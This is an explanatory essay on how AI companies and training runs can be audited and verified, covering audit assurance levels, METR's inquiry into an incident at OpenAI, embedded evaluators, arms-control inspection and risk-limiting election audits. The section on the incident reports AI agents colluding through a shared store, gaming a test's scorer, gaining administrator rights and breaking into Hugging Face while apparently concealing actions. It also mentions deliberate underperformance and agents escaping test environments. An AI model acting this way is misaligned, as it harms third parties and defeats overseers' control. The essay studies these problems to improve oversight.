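| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and authority to examine any area of concern | Whether there are subtler errors, with some protection against deliberate deception |
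| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of systems, hardware and governance | That the company is not deceiving the auditor in any way that matters |

Audits at the first two levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, can find mistakes but are less likely to uncover fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year, given investment in standard methods and in protecting companies' secrets. They did not yet consider the two highest levels feasible.

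The levels differ partly in what the auditor has to take on trust. At AAL-1, a company can state in writing how it trained a model. At AAL-2, the auditor reproduces a sample of the company's internal tests to verify that it ran them as described, looks for signs that a model underperforms on purpose, and checks statistically whether the audited model is the one customers use.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit can reach correct findings about what it examined but still give a wrong picture of the company. An auditor may find that a flagship product is well controlled but never examine a riskier internal model. Or the public interface may be secure while thieves can reach the weights by another route. More tests of the flagship product would not reveal either problem, so a finished audit of one system does not support a conclusion about the whole company.

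The levels help a reader interpret an audit that has ended, but they don't include a rule for when to end one. The table that defines them has columns for duration, access, methods and readiness, but none for the strength of evidence required. A team could spend six months at a company with the access that AAL-2 requires and still be unable to explain a gap in the compute records. Under the accountants' rule, that gap would prevent a clean opinion if it was material.

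The proposal is stricter than most current practice about what happens after an audit. Every finding should state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on an outside inquiry into the incident. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total.

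OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. It defined the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in by agents into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repetition. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

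The investigators found that OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through a specified vulnerability. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way, so many agents had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software store, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

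OpenAI extended the inquiry twice. It first invited the investigators for two days at the end of July. They had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the set could give a distorted picture of what the other agents were doing. OpenAI invited the team back for two days in early August to clarify how it had compiled the data. After METR described the remaining gaps in its second internal report, OpenAI responded by arranging a third visit, which the original terms had not promised. It also supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

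METR then checked the new set for completeness by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, although parts of many transcripts were missing. The check was a valid test of completeness because it compared two separate records. It was also demanding, because an investigator who samples 100 messages can fail to trace at most one and still be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the messages came from agents outside the set.

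A larger sample would not have resolved other doubts. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights on a cluster that ran the software store. METR considers it unlikely that the agents altered the messages but could not rule it out, and reading more messages from the same copy would not have helped. The investigators also had far too much text to read, so they left most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the attacking agents. These copies made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR could not rule out that the copies had lied. A second analysis by the same model could have repeated these errors.

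The investigators were still learning when the inquiry ended. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Ajeya Cotra of METR told reporters that the team's view changed in big ways over the six days, and that it learned about the complex way the agents organised themselves only on the last day. When the latest day of work has changed the investigators' view that much, another day is probably worthwhile.

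Whether six days were enough depends on the decision the evidence was meant to inform. The evidence was ample for deciding whether agents had collaborated and tried to conceal their actions, and further transcripts were unlikely to reverse the answer, but it was not enough to decide whether OpenAI could safely continue. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, argued that the excluded break-in at OpenAI was probably more important for judging the incident's severity and whether the company was fixing the problem. OpenAI published its own report on the whole two months, but METR had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims.

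The causes also remained open. One OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed each other's instructions, but investigating this was out of scope. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants a wider inquiry after serious incidents, in which investigators would trace the behaviour back to its origins in training, with access to the training data and the ability to run the models involved. In the accountants' terms, METR could give an opinion on the attack, with reservations about the data, but would have had to disclaim an opinion on the cause and the remedy.

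### Evaluators inside the companies

Two weeks after METR's report, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed a more lasting arrangement. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, with access comparable to what the companies' own risk teams have, and would publish their findings. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access".

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an independent evaluator. In October it announced a second arrangement, with METR, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company laptops, desks and internal tools. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-tier system, with METR at first the only evaluator in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle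 tier have less access but may publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and the AI company Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce has published some of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo has published some of its own in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

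| Evaluator and company | Time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | From October 2026 | Broadly that of Anthropic's risk teams | No prior approval; redactions in limited categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Six people, with defined rules for access to training, evaluations and internal use | Public reports, with the right to explain their limits |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A few models, selected evaluations and many transcripts; OpenAI decides on further requests | No results on internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions |

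The two pilots at OpenAI have an end date that does not depend on what the evaluators find. This is reasonable for a pilot, and Transluce plans to follow with a broader assessment in early 2027, although the details are not final. A fixed date becomes a problem if the company presents the end of the pilot as the end of the inquiry. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the pilots fall short of what Altman promised.

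### Money, conversations and redactions

The evaluators' funding affects how long they can continue and how willing they are to object. Anthropic pays Accenture directly but has discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture and Anthropic have also had a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

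Refusing payment removes only part of the pressure on an evaluator. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computation gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, METR says it was aware that it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but an evaluator that depends on being invited back has a reason to accept the company's view of when the work is finished.

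Critics objected most to OpenAI's limits on conversations between assessors and employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Assessors also cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

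Employees may also hesitate to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed the two employees' account and said they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an auditor learns less from an absence of complaints if staff are afraid to complain.

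Evaluators who become close to the staff may have the opposite problem. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors find it harder to criticise a company where they have a desk and friends. He still considers access to people more useful than access to documents, because an auditor with a million documents can achieve as little as one with none.

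The third dispute concerns publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text, but that it redacts confidential information as standard practice.

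METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was open to several plausible interpretations, so readers cannot judge whether they would have drawn the same conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details could help other companies go faster. He added that this review was separate from the embedded evaluators' work.

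Financial auditors don't publish their working papers either, but in the United States a public oversight board inspects samples of their work and can penalise firms that signed off on too little evidence. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI auditors. Until one exists, the closest equivalent at OpenAI is the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive Transluce's unredacted findings and can hear complaints from Transluce about access. The committee can see whether the redactions hide something important, but it belongs to the organisation that controls OpenAI.

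### Reporting why the work stopped

AI evaluators have begun to disclose the limits of their audits, much as financial auditors do in a qualified opinion. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. METR's November report lists important evidence that it could and could not discuss. AEF-1, the voluntary standard that recommends at least 20 business days, also includes questions about the conditions of an evaluation and about conflicts of interest. Such disclosures can help a reader recognise an audit that ended before it was complete. Financial auditors must withhold a favourable conclusion when their access was too limited, but no general rule yet requires this of AI evaluators.

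Such a rule needs a definite claim to test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes designing evaluations to verify or falsify the developer's stated safety claims. Suppose a company claims that its monitoring catches at least 95% of attempts by agents to leave their test environment. If the evaluator stages 59 varied attempts and the monitoring catches all of them, the evaluator can accept the claim with 95% confidence, provided the staged attempts resemble real ones. A plan that allows for one miss needs 93 attempts.

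If the company ends the visit after 30 attempts and all 30 were caught, the evidence supports a catch rate of only about 90%. The evaluator can report that figure and why the visit ended, but cannot confirm the company's claim.

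## How checking software differs from checking physical goods

After watching a crew destroy a missile, inspectors under the INF Treaty could strike it off the list. If a developer deletes a file of model weights in front of an inspector, the inspector knows only that this copy is gone.

An AI training run involves physical goods (chips, power supply and buildings) and files (weights, code and data). Much of what arms inspectors do carries over to the physical goods.

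| Question | Missiles and nuclear material | Chips, power and buildings | Weights, code and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an inspector count them? | Yes, or weigh them | Yes, if the register is complete | Only the copies the owner shows |
| Can the owner copy them? | Only with a factory or plant | Only a chip maker can make more chips | Yes, exactly and at almost no cost |
| How easily can the owner move them? | By road, rail or ship | Chips in crates; buildings not at all | Over a network or on a portable drive |
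| Does an alteration leave a trace? | Often | Usually, because tampering tends to damage the chip | Only if the owner committed to the file beforehand |
| Do permitted and forbidden uses look different? | For missiles mostly, for nuclear plants hardly | Hardly, because the same chips train models and serve customers | Hardly, because the same model can serve both |
| Can an inspector confirm destruction? | Yes | Yes | Only for the copy in question |

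A model's capability fits none of these columns. It depends on the weights and on the prompts, tools and computing power used with them, so an inspector cannot count it, seal it or watch it being destroyed.

The largest difference is that software is easy to copy. At two bytes per weight, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. An inspector can therefore rely on a deletion only if they already have evidence that no copy has left the building. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights inside a data centre and monitoring it closely. If its outgoing connection carried at most one megabyte a second, copying those 810 gigabytes over it would take more than nine days. A developer who deletes the weights but keeps the code and data can still train the model again, but would need the chips again, which an inspector can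 monitor.

A verifier can be almost finished with the physical side of an audit and have barely begun the software side. Suppose inspectors have located all of a developer's 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, these chips can perform about 10^26 FLOP in a month, which puts a firm upper limit on what the developer could have trained. The inspectors still don't know whether the chips trained one large model or answered customers' questions. Similarly, an auditor who has re-run every segment of a declared run learns nothing about chips that weren't used in that run. The verifier should therefore decide separately when to stop on each side, and not treat a complete count of chips as evidence of which models were trained.

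### Weapons that look like civilian goods

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued in 2023 that two properties of a technology affect whether states can agree to limit it. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and states need more monitoring when the two look alike. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When it is widely used, an inspector checking one weapon will also see much that is unrelated to that weapon.

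They examined 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, which made 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Two cases, including long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft: often limits that states check through their own intelligence or tightly restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Six cases, including nuclear technology: agreement often possible, sometimes with intrusive inspections | Five cases, including drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

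The one exception among the last five is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart, as happened with long-range rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and took off from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

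Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control AI to fail. They argue that signs of military use would be buried in the code, which states would refuse to reveal because AI will be part of so many other systems. This is a forecast from their theory, since AI is not one of the 29 cases. They left out technologies that serve only as components or aids to weapons, such as microprocessors, and AI arguably resembles these. They acknowledge that most of the excluded technologies were widely used and had military and civilian uses that were hard to tell apart, and that states had little to gain from limiting them. The cases therefore can't show what would happen if states badly wanted to limit a technology of this kind.

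The argument also depends on what an agreement restricts. A limit on the size of training runs applies to military and civilian models alike, so the verifier only has to tell large training runs from other uses of the chips. In the four-chip prototype described earlier, ordinary training moved at least 100,000 times as much data between machines as answering text requests did. That makes the two easy to tell apart, unless a prover tries to disguise one as the other. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish because it consists mostly of inference. By contrast, a ban on using an approved model for covert propaganda would be as hard to check as Vaynman and Volpe predict.

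States could also deliberately make the difference larger, as missile silos happened to do. Scher and Thiergart include chips that can only run finished models in their list of technologies whose development should start early. If most data centres used such chips, inspectors could concentrate on the rest.

### Inspections that reveal too much

A state may refuse inspections even if it has nothing to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a state that could arm in secret and another that watches it. In each period, an attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ, and everyone then knows about it. If it has not yet succeeded, monitoring reveals it with probability τ. The attempt therefore comes to light with probability

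λ + (1 − λ)τ.

Leaving aside the discount for later payoffs, an agreement can hold only if this probability, multiplied by the most the watching state can offer for compliance, is at least the expected gain from arming minus its cost. Inspections help by raising τ. But they may also show the watching state where to strike or whom to recruit, which makes the inspected state weaker in a conflict. If they weaken it too much, the watching state gains more by breaking the agreement and exploiting its advantage. No agreement can hold if every level of openness that would reliably reveal cheating also weakens the inspected state that much.

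Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods. They argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections needed for a general limit on arms because they would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The most successful agreement of the time covered only large warships, which each side could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements were also limited to weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

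Vaynman and Volpe add that officials on both sides feared INF inspectors would learn about other weapons and factories, and that the inspections' end date reduced this risk. An inspection regime may therefore end because continued access could expose the inspected side's other secrets, regardless of what the inspectors have found.

Agreement is harder to reach on AI training than in the model, because a developer could keep a finished AI system secret, whereas a state that succeeds in arming becomes visibly stronger. With λ = 30% and τ = 20%, an attempt comes to light 44% of the time in the model. If success stays hidden and monitoring finds it no more easily than an unfinished attempt, that falls to 20%, and monitoring would have to improve to bring it back to 44%.

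Checking software could also make agreement easier because it can reveal less. The inspectors in Coe and Vaynman's cases were people who saw whatever was in front of them. A sealed computer that re-runs a segment and releases only "match" or "no match" would tell the verifier almost nothing else. If it worked as intended, states could raise τ without giving up much security. The computer would protect the weights, code and data, but not the buildings. An inspector who counts chips learns where the data centre is and how it gets its power, which an enemy could use to attack it. The sealed computer could also contain a hidden channel for stealing secrets, so both sides would have to examine it.

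### What is easier to check in software

A computation can be repeated, and if the software is exactly reproducible, every honest repetition gives the same result to the last bit. Weapons inspectors, by contrast, could not ask Iraq to make its anthrax again so that somebody could measure it.

Making later changes to records detectable also takes little storage. SHA-256, a common method for making cryptographic fingerprints, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes, so a run with 10,000 segments needs only 320 kilobytes of fingerprints. Fingerprints from the 1980s would have let Blix check whether anyone had since rewritten Iraq's air force document or its declaration, but not which of the two gave the true number of bombs.

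Finally, a program can draw samples and compare them without anyone visiting the site, which makes it worth running more checks before stopping. Making checks ten times cheaper has the same effect as making a detection ten times more valuable, which justified about 45 more checks when 5% of the items were false. If only 0.1% are false, it justifies about 2,300 more, which is practical for a computer but would take two of Shavit's chip inspectors more than a year.

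All these advantages apply only to computations that the developer has declared and recorded.

### A count with a formal end

Election officials also have to check the output of software they cannot fully trust. Appel and Stark (2020) expect 100 to 1,000 bugs per million lines of code in voting machines, a small portion of which an attacker could exploit. An operating system with 50 million lines would contain 5,000 to 50,000 bugs. Nobody can examine such a machine and certify that it counts votes correctly, so officials compare its result with paper ballots.

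A risk-limiting audit makes this kind of comparison and has a formal rule for when to stop. As Lindeman and Stark (2012) explain, officials examine randomly chosen ballots until they have strong evidence that the announced winner won. If they never get it, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop before a full hand count if the announced winner actually lost. Verified Voting (2020), a nonprofit that promotes secure elections, says that an audit with a 5% limit has at least a 95% chance of correcting a wrong outcome. Like a detection probability, the limit is not the chance that the result is wrong.

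The simplest version is ballot polling, in which officials look only at the votes on the ballots they draw. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues, 2020) describes the most widely used stopping rule, BRAVO. It works like the e-process used to test a developer's claim, except that the auditor bets against the hypothesis that the election was a tie. The evidence starts at 1. If *p* is the winner's announced share in a two-candidate race, each ballot for the winner multiplies the evidence by 2*p*, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 2(1 − *p*). With a 5% risk limit, the audit stops when the evidence reaches 20.

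If the winner has 55% of the vote, a margin of ten percentage points, the factors are 1.1 and 0.9. An average ballot then adds

0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.005

to the logarithm of the evidence. To reach ln 20, which is about 3, the audit needs roughly 600 ballots. With a margin of one point, the factors are 1.01 and 0.99, the average gain is only 0.00005, and the audit needs roughly 60,000 ballots. A margin one-tenth as wide therefore takes a hundred times as many.

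Lindeman and Stark give figures for a 10% risk limit: about 480 ballots for a ten-point margin and 3,860 for a four-point margin. A 5% limit requires 1.3 times as much evidence (the ratio of ln 20 to ln 10), or about 620 ballots for the ten-point margin. That is slightly more than 600 because they bet on a share one point below the announced one, so that a winner who did slightly worse than announced seldom causes an unnecessary full count.

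The size of the electorate hardly affects how many ballots an audit must examine. Lindeman and Stark calculate that officials could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 victory in California, where he received 61.1% of the vote, by examining about 97 of 13.7 million ballots.

Officials need far fewer ballots in a close race if the machine keeps a record of how it read each one. They check that these records add up to the announced result and then compare a random sample of them with the paper. At a 10% risk limit, Lindeman and Stark's rule requires

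4.8/*m*

ballots when every comparison matches, where *m* is the margin as a share of all ballots. That is 48 ballots for a margin of ten points and 480 for one point, compared with about 46,000 for ballot polling in the second case. If the machine gave the winner a vote that belonged to a loser, the required sample grows by 7/*m*, or 70 ballots at a margin of ten points. Errors in the winner's favour therefore prolong the audit automatically, and nobody has to decide whether they were innocent.

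Merced County in California used a variant of this method in 2011. Its voting system could not report how it had read each ballot, so officials scanned all 7,120 ballots and a student counted them with his own software. Auditors compared 198 of the software's readings with the paper ballots, found no differences and stopped.

Re-running segments of a declared training run resembles a comparison audit of an election, since the verifier checks individual records against an independent result. Election auditors can check far fewer ballots when they compare smaller units. Stark (2023) estimates that a statewide audit in California with a 5% risk limit would need about 70 ballots if officials compared single ballots, but about 26,700 if they compared whole batches. Smaller segments also helped the verifier of a training run in this way.

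Checking in rounds can also delay stopping. Zagórski and colleagues give an example in which the evidence is sufficient after 22 ballots. Officials who draw ballots in rounds of 20 and test only the running total after each round don't stop until the 80th, because the evidence is no longer sufficient at 40 or 60 ballots. Zagórski and colleagues designed the ATHENA rule for rounds, and it needs about half as many ballots in the first round as BRAVO does when officials test only after each round. A verifier who re-runs segments in large batches should likewise choose a rule designed for batches.

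### What could serve as the paper ballot

Election auditors can stop early because a full hand count can show who won if the sample is inconclusive. Weak evidence therefore makes more work for them but doesn't leave the result in doubt.

The paper record also has to be trustworthy. Ronald Rivest and John Wack proposed that voting systems should be software independent. In Lindeman and Stark's wording, an undetected change or error in the software must not be able to cause an undetectable change or error in the outcome. When voters mark paper ballots themselves, a faulty program can miscount the ballots but can't rewrite them. A paper record printed by the machine is weaker evidence, because voters may not look at it.

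Verified Voting's *Risk-Limiting Audit Methods* (2020) also requires a secure chain of custody and a manifest that lists the ballot containers and the number of ballots in each. The manifest must not rely on data from the voting system. Lindeman and Stark warn that the audit may be "mere theater" without convincing evidence that nobody has added, removed or changed ballots.

A developer's own checkpoints and logs are more like the machine's printout than a ballot, even if a commitment prevents the developer from changing them later. Fingerprints from network taps are closer to a ballot because a separate device makes them. A chip register and power readings could together serve as the manifest, since they show how much computation the records have to account for.

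None of these is fully independent of software. A voter can read a ballot, but nobody can read a fingerprint without a computer, and both the tap and the computer may have faults. Cankaya's arrangement, in which machines trusted by each side must reach the same result, partly makes up for this. A single faulty machine would cause a visible disagreement, but a fault shared by both could still go unnoticed.

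A claim about a model's capabilities has nothing like the paper ballots in an election audit. The training records show how the developer made the model, but nobody recorded its abilities at the time. More testing can reveal further abilities, but no finite set of tests is equivalent to counting every ballot.

An audit of a whole declaration would have to cover several claims, such as those about compute, data and safety tests. Elections with complicated rules pose a similar problem. *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (Stark, 2020) divides such an election into simple hypotheses, each of which would have to be false if the announced result is right. The audit may stop without a full count only after rejecting all of them. By the same logic, an auditor could not stop auditing a training run because the compute total was well supported while the claim about its data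 was unresolved.

### Why a full re-run is a poor fallback

The obvious equivalent of a full hand count is to repeat the entire training run. Training Llama 3.1 405B took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A verifier with 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would need about three years to repeat that run. To finish in a month, the verifier would need about 37,000 H100s, which is the kind of large cluster that such agreements are meant to monitor.

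Unlike a ballot recount, which creates no new votes, repeating a training run also recreates the model, even if that model is forbidden. The verifier would end up with a second copy unless it deleted each segment's result after comparing it.

A verifier would learn less from even a complete re-run than election officials learn from a hand count of paper ballots. Officials know who won even when the hand count differs from the machine count, but a verifier whose re-run doesn't match the developer's record knows only that the record is wrong, not what the chips did instead.

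A risk limit holds only if the auditor can carry out the fallback. An auditor who promises a full re-run that nobody can afford will stop when the money runs out, and the 5% limit will no longer hold. A more credible fallback is the one suggested for inconclusive capability tests, a restriction that stays in force until the evidence is sufficient. For example, the developer might be barred from releasing the model or starting a larger run. If the verifier can check compliance, the restriction would give the developer a reason to supply better evidence, though it would not reveal the truth as a hand count does.

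### Whether adequate verification is achievable

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually become confident that others are following rules on large-scale AI. They found a plausible answer to every practical difficulty they identified, including many ways of cheating. They draw on existing literature, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis. They expect the technical layers to remain open to circumvention until researchers make substantial progress on the problems they list.

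Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about the near term. They think many agreements could probably be verified even if states needed this very soon, given enough political will and some cooperation from the inspected states. Although they say the great majority of the methods they discuss need years of development, they think physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, inspectors who may enter a data centre can do without chips that report their own location. One type of device that could be added to existing chips might take less than two years to design and test. They are less hopeful about model evaluations, and warn that many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify even after the security problems are solved.

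The history that Coe and Vaynman describe is a reason to doubt checks that rely on access, because access is what states have most often refused. Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic for the same reason. Neither study shows that a method of checking AI would fail technically, and neither Baker and colleagues nor Scher and Thiergart show that rival governments would accept one. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether engineers can build devices that check a computation without revealing it, and whether both sides would trust them. To gather evidence on this, two governments could install such devices in a data centre with no secret work in it, and each could then try to cheat the devices and to steal information through them.

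If the devices failed, states might have to fall back on counting chips and limiting cluster size, which require less knowledge of the software but do not show what any model can do. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead of possession for technologies of this kind. Other states could observe the effects of an attack without inspecting the code behind it. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage was done. A further difficulty for AI is that the weights may exist in many copies by then.
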